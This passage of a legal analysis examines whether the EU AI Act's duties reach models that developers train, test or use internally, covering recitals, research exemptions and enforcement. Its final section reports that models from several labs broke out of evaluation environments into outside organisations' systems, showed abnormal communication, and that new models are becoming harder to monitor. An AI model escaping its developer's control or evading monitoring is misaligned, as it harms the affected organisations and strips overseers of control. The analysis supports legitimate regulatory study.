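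Suppose the Rotterdam company did train the language model inside its hiring tool. Because the tool affects applicants' rights, the exception would not apply. The company would need technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, even though no outsider has ever used the model. If it used the model only to search old meeting notes, the exception would probably apply.

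It is less clear what counts as essential at an AI company. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot, or produces its training data, may well be essential to a service for third parties, while a model that drafts internal memos is not. Research on a successor model is harder to classify because the service that will depend on it does not exist yet.

The next sentence of recital 97 may make this uncertainty irrelevant for the most capable models. Because of their potential for serious harm, "models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This sentence directly follows the exception, so the most natural reading is that the exception does not apply to these models. The European Commission read it this way in early 2025. Under its questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a developer that builds its model into its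 own system and puts that system into service also places the model on the market, unless the use meets both conditions of the exception and the model does not have systemic risk.

On this reading, a small developer can use its own ordinary model for office work without model duties, but a developer of a systemic-risk model cannot. Despite the word "always", the developer must still have placed the model on the market in some way, for example by putting a system that contains it into service in the Union. Even a dangerous model does not meet any trigger if it exists only as a file of weights on a server in Virginia.

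### The Commission's example of internal use

The Commission's 2025 guidelines go further than the recital. Their list of ways to place a model on the market, reproduced by the law firm Freshfields, ends with using the model for internal processes that either are essential to something the company supplies to others or affect people's rights in the Union. These uses fall outside the recital's exception, but the Commission presents them as a trigger in their own right. The example does not require the model to be integrated into a system or put into service.

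Pistillo cites the example to support the broad reading of "placing on the market". In practice, it is the most useful support that advocates of this reading have, because the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. It is weaker as legal reasoning, because a use can fall outside an exception without being a supply to a market, and the example does not address whether this use is one.

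The example also matters for territorial scope, because it does not depend on where the developer's staff are. A company in California could fit the example by using an unreleased model to run a service for customers in the EU. The table applies the arguments to such a company, assuming that the model has systemic risk.

| Use of the internal system | Basis for covering the system | Basis for covering the model |
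|---|---|---|
| The company's own engineers in Dublin have access | Own use in the Union | Integration |
| Engineers at its Irish subsidiary have access | Supply to a deployer for first use | Integration |
| Only staff in California have access, but the model is essential to a service for EU customers | Output used in the Union, if the service delivers the system's output | The guidelines' example |
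| Only staff in California have access, and they send research results to Dublin | Output used in the Union | Doubtful, unless the research is essential to a service in the EU |
| Users, output and everyone affected are outside the EU | None | None |

The company can avoid the first two situations by blocking its staff in the EU from using the system. It can avoid the third only by not using the model in any work on its European products, which would be much harder for a company that uses its best internal model throughout its engineering.

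### The argument from purpose

Finally, Pistillo argues that excluding internal models would be perverse, because the Act would apply to internal systems built on narrow, weaker models but not to internal general-purpose models, which are often a company's most capable. Recital 110 lists models that train other models among the possible sources of systemic risk. The code of practice also treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and it requires signatories to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate others. It would be strange to recognise these risks but exclude models used inside companies, where the risks are most likely to arise.

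The reply is that the Act regulates a market. Legislators made placing on the market the only trigger for models and gave model providers lighter duties than providers of high-risk systems. Pistillo acknowledges this in a footnote, quoting the commentators Van Eecke and Regenhardt, who describe the model duties as a "light" version of those for systems. He accepts that excluding internal models might be consistent with that design.

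The perverse result arises in full only if excluding an internal model also excludes the systems built on it. An opponent of coverage can argue that only the model is excluded. A hiring tool built on a very powerful internal model would then still be a high-risk system in service, with the same duties as one built on a weak model.

The reply is fairly convincing for ordinary models, because much of Article 53 exists to inform companies that build on a model, and no other company builds on an internal model. It is much less convincing for models with systemic risk, because the risks behind Article 55 can arise before a model has any customers, for example if it escapes its developer's control.

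## The case that internal testing and use fall outside the Act

The simplest argument against covering internal use of models is that the Act has only one trigger for models, placing on the market. A developer that trains a model and keeps it in-house has not supplied it to anyone, so it has not placed the model on the market. Product law does not cover a manufacturer's use of its own product unless a particular law includes it, and the AI Act includes such use only for systems.

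Pistillo acknowledges that little of that distinction would remain under the broad reading of "placing on the market", on which supplying one's own staff is enough. Courts usually assume that legislators who use two terms in the same sentence mean two different things.

The definition of a general-purpose AI model supports the same conclusion. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a literal reading, a model in that phase is not legally a general-purpose AI model, so the Act's duties for such models cannot apply to it. Zhang Ying makes this argument in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese-language Huxiu article on unreleased models. Zhang calls the exclusion a structural gap that still leaves real room for interpretation about evaluations before release.

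The literal reading, however, conflicts with some of the Act's duties. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training starts, and must assess risks that stem from a model's development. Nobody could owe those duties at the time if a model under development were not a general-purpose AI model. The words "before they are placed on the market" may also imply a later release, in which case the exclusion would not cover a developer that never plans one. Opponents can reply that it would be odd to regulate a model more heavily because its developer has decided not to sell it.

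When the European Parliament and Council amended Article 3 in July 2026, they redefined "safety component" and added two definitions of smaller companies, but left point 63 unchanged. Little follows from this, because the amendment was meant to simplify the Act, not to settle its scope.

California's Senate Bill 53 is an example of an explicit rule because it names "internal use". Illinois went further in July 2026, according to Zhang's article for Huxiu, by naming development itself as a trigger, although the main disclosure duties in both states still begin when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. The contrast with the AI Act is weak evidence of what EU legislators meant in 2024, because California legislated a year later. The AI Act's own contrast between systems and models is better evidence.

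### Whether a recital can add a trigger

The most persuasive argument for covering models depends on the integration rule in recital 97, which does not appear in any of the Act's articles. In *Nilsson* (Case C-162/97, 1998), the Court of Justice held that the preamble to an EU law has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (Case C-136/04, 2005), it added that a preamble cannot support an interpretation clearly contrary to the wording of those provisions. Pistillo lists several later rulings to the same effect, up to *Secab* (Case C-423/23) in 2026.

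He defends his use of recital 97 by citing *Casa Fleischhandels* (Case 215/88, 1989), in which the Court accepted that a recital may cast light on the interpretation of a rule. In the same sentence, the Court said that a recital cannot itself constitute a rule.

How much this weakens the integration argument depends on who uses the system. If a developer offers a chatbot to the public, the recital only confirms that supplying the system also supplies the model inside it. If only the developer's own staff use the system, nothing is supplied to a market, and the recital would have to create a supply rather than confirm one. In that case, opponents of coverage have the better argument, as long as "supply" on the Union market keeps its ordinary meaning.

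Pistillo is stricter with recital 109 than with recital 97. Recital 109 appears to exempt anyone who develops or uses a model for scientific research, which is wider than the exemption in Article 2(6), and he rejects that reading because a recital cannot derogate from an article. He could defend the difference by arguing that recital 109 contradicts an article whereas recital 97 fills a gap, but opponents dispute that there is a gap.

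Developers cannot rely too heavily on recitals either. The exception for "purely internal processes" appears only in recital 97, so it would be a doubtful basis for exempting an internal model that the articles did cover. But the limited weight of recitals can also help developers. Recital 97 describes the exclusion in Article 3(63) as limited to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. The article itself has no such limit, so a model might stay excluded even if staff sometimes use it for other work.

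### Testing before either trigger

The Act also has two research exemptions, which apply to systems as well as models. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before a provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The current text, in Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope*, adds that such work must comply with other EU law and that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

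This exemption gives opponents limited help because it ends when a developer puts a system into service, and the dispute is partly about whether internal use does that. Pistillo therefore treats Article 2(8) as consistent with the Act's scope rule rather than as an exception to it. The exemption covers the evaluation of a new coding agent but, if the own-use argument is right, not the agent's later work in the engineering department.

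It is unclear where testing stops. Pistillo divides development into planning and experiments, pre-training, and the later training that refines a model, and notes that Article 2(8) could cover all or only some of these stages. Developers also test models by letting staff work with early versions. An engineer who writes production code with an unfinished model and reports its faults is both testing and using it. A workable criterion, as in the Rotterdam company's trial run on old applications, would be whether anything outside the evaluation depends on the output.

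The real-world exception covers only what Article 3(57) defines as real-world testing, which is temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. The definition does not mention models, so a developer that tests a bare model could argue that the exception does not apply to it. But most evaluations of agents involve a model with tools and an interface, which is a system.

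### Research as the only purpose

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models, along with their output, if their developer built them specifically for scientific research and development and put them into service for that "sole purpose". Unlike Article 2(8), it still applies after internal use has begun, so it could exempt a system that researchers use every day.

The exemption covers only systems that a developer built for scientific research and uses for nothing else, which rules out most general-purpose assistants. Recital 25 bases the exemption on respect for freedom of science. It also keeps other AI systems under the Act even when people use them for research, so a general coding agent is not exempt just because a scientist uses it for research.

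The exemption is harder to apply when a system built only for science contains a general-purpose model. It refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo suggests that the "or" might allow the system to qualify even if the model does not. The developer could then still owe duties for the model even though the system is exempt. Pistillo notes that another chapter of the same commentary takes a different view.

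Recital 25 also mentions "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting system or model is placed on the market or put into service. This implies that scientific research is a separate category, but the Act defines neither term. Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. REACH defines scientific research as experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product- and process-oriented research is scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance, and it can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. The European Chemicals Agency considers conditions controlled if procedures are in place to minimise or control people's exposure and the risks to the environment, for example by letting only qualified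 people handle the substance.

Pistillo takes two criteria from these definitions, scale and purpose. On the scientific side, he places "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to show a fault such as deception so that researchers can study it, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations. One of his examples is a set of small models, similar to the outdated GPT-2, that OpenAI trained with most of their weights forced to zero to make the computations easier to follow. Another is a model that Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. On the product side, he places training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems, and work to make better use of the processors that train them.

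The comparison has several weaknesses, some of which Pistillo acknowledges:

- Science can be very large. About 3,000 authors signed the paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and nobody would call that product development.
- Purpose is hard to pin down on its own. A new learning method may begin as basic research and end up as the architecture of the next commercial model.
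- One tonne is also the amount at which REACH generally requires companies to register a substance. Article 2(6) has no comparable figure, in computing power or anything else.
- REACH does not regulate product-oriented research in full either, since a company can get a five-year exemption from registration for it.

Data protection law suggests a wider reading. Michèle Finck's 2025 article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* draws a parallel between the AI Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as Pistillo notes. Under recital 159 of that regulation, scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research, with no limit on scale. On that reading, much of what a frontier laboratory does would count as scientific research. But the data protection rules only relax some duties for researchers, while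 Article 2(6) removes a system from the AI Act completely, which is a reason to read it more narrowly. A broad reading would also leave little in recital 25's category of product-oriented research.

The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* mentions requests for clearer guidance on both exemptions, especially for pre-clinical research and product development. Pre-clinical research differs greatly from using a model to automate AI research, so guidance written for those areas may not settle how the exemptions apply to frontier developers.

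### Using a model to build its successor

Suppose a developer has an unreleased model that writes training code, designs experiments and generates data for the next model. Article 2(8) covers work on the next model, because that work is development before any release. The older model is harder to exempt, because staff now rely on its output, and it would be a considerable stretch to call that "testing".

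Article 2(6) does not fit well either, because the successor is usually a future product. Pistillo thinks a system custom-built for research that is not aimed at a product could qualify. He also suggests that "scientific research and development" may refer to scientific projects in general rather than to AI research. If so, the exemption might cover a model that helps biologists but could never cover one that helps AI engineers.

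The activity is therefore most naturally described as use. For the system built around the older model, this raises the own-use argument again. For the model itself, opponents have a stronger argument in Article 3(63) than in either research exemption, because that article excludes models "used for" research and development before release. The phrase can cover research that a model carries out on other models, as well as research on the model itself. The context suggests it covers only research on the model itself, since the article also lists prototyping, which a developer does to the model it is building. Recital 110's concern about models that train other models also supports this narrower reading, although on the broader reading the concern could still apply to models already on the market.

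| Internal activity | Article 2(8): research and testing before a trigger | Article 2(6): scientific research only | Article 3(63): exclusion from the model definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a new agent for dangerous capabilities | Exempt, unless the testing is in real-world conditions | Not exempt if the agent also has a commercial purpose | Probably excluded |
| Training a small model to deceive, in order to study deception | Exempt before the model is in use | Probably exempt | Excluded, if the model is general-purpose at all |
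| Using an unreleased model to write training code for its successor | Exempt for the successor only | Probably not exempt | Arguably excluded |
| Using an unreleased model to draft the company's contracts | Not exempt | Not exempt | Probably not excluded |

Even in the last row, opponents can argue that the developer has not placed the model on the market. If no trigger has occurred, they do not need an exemption for the model, but they often need one for systems because putting into service expressly includes own use.

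### The incidents of summer 2026

In summer 2026, OpenAI models gained access to Hugging Face's systems during internal evaluations, and Anthropic models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations in the same way. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, involving a Gemini model and three companies.

On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office formally requested information from model providers for the first time, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed the requests on 29 August. She told the Act's scientific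 panel on 9 October that they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered, among other topics, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

On 14 October, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. She did not name any company, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic the same day as the companies under investigation. Both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office considered these insufficient. In November, a Commission spokesperson described further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices.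 Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these events. According to Constantin, they object that the research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. The argument is strong for a model that its developer has never released or used for ordinary work. Zhang's article for Huxiu describes the OpenAI model as a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Zhang also reports that outside experts found OpenAI staff had noticed abnormal communication by models in May and June and let training continue. If so, the alleged failure took place in the phase that Article 2(8) excludes from the Act.

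The AI Office could respond in at least three ways. First, it could argue that some of the models were already on the market. Article 2(8) would not protect tests of an unreleased version if the Commission's same-model rule treats that version as already released. The result could therefore differ between the two companies, and even between two models in the same test.

Another answer is that the evaluations became testing in real-world conditions once the models reached real companies. This is weaker, because the definition concerns testing that a developer sets up outside a simulated environment, and neither developer planned to test its models on these organisations. The AI Office might reply that the actual conditions matter more than the planned ones, but it is hard to describe an accident as a way of gathering data about a system's intended use. It has a better argument from the REACH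 comparison, which is that if scientific research requires controlled conditions, a developer whose controls failed would find it harder to claim the exemption in Article 2(6).

The last answer is that the incidents could count as a failure by the companies to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, attributes this view to people familiar with the matter, cited in a Bloomberg report. Article 55(1)(b) partly supports this view, since it covers risks that stem from a model's development. But the duty to assess these risks falls on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, so the AI Office still has to identify a model for which the company owed it.

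Incident reporting raises the same problem. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about it. Under the same-model rule, a developer may have to report the escape of a model that shares a pre-training run with a released one, while an equally harmful escape by a model from a new run may go unreported. An incident must also be "serious" under Article 3(49), which covers harms such as death, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Unauthorised access to a company's systems does not automatically qualify.

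The requests for information do not show that the Commission has rejected the research exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers of other models on the market, so the AI Office can question them whatever the status of their internal models. According to Stanciuc, the Commission said as of 6 December 2026 that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January.

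Timing may also complicate a penalty, because the provision on fines for model providers took effect only in August 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its incident in July. A fine would be easier to defend for failures that continued after the provision took effect. The Commission could also limit a first case to the companies' duties for models they had already released, and so avoid deciding whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company.
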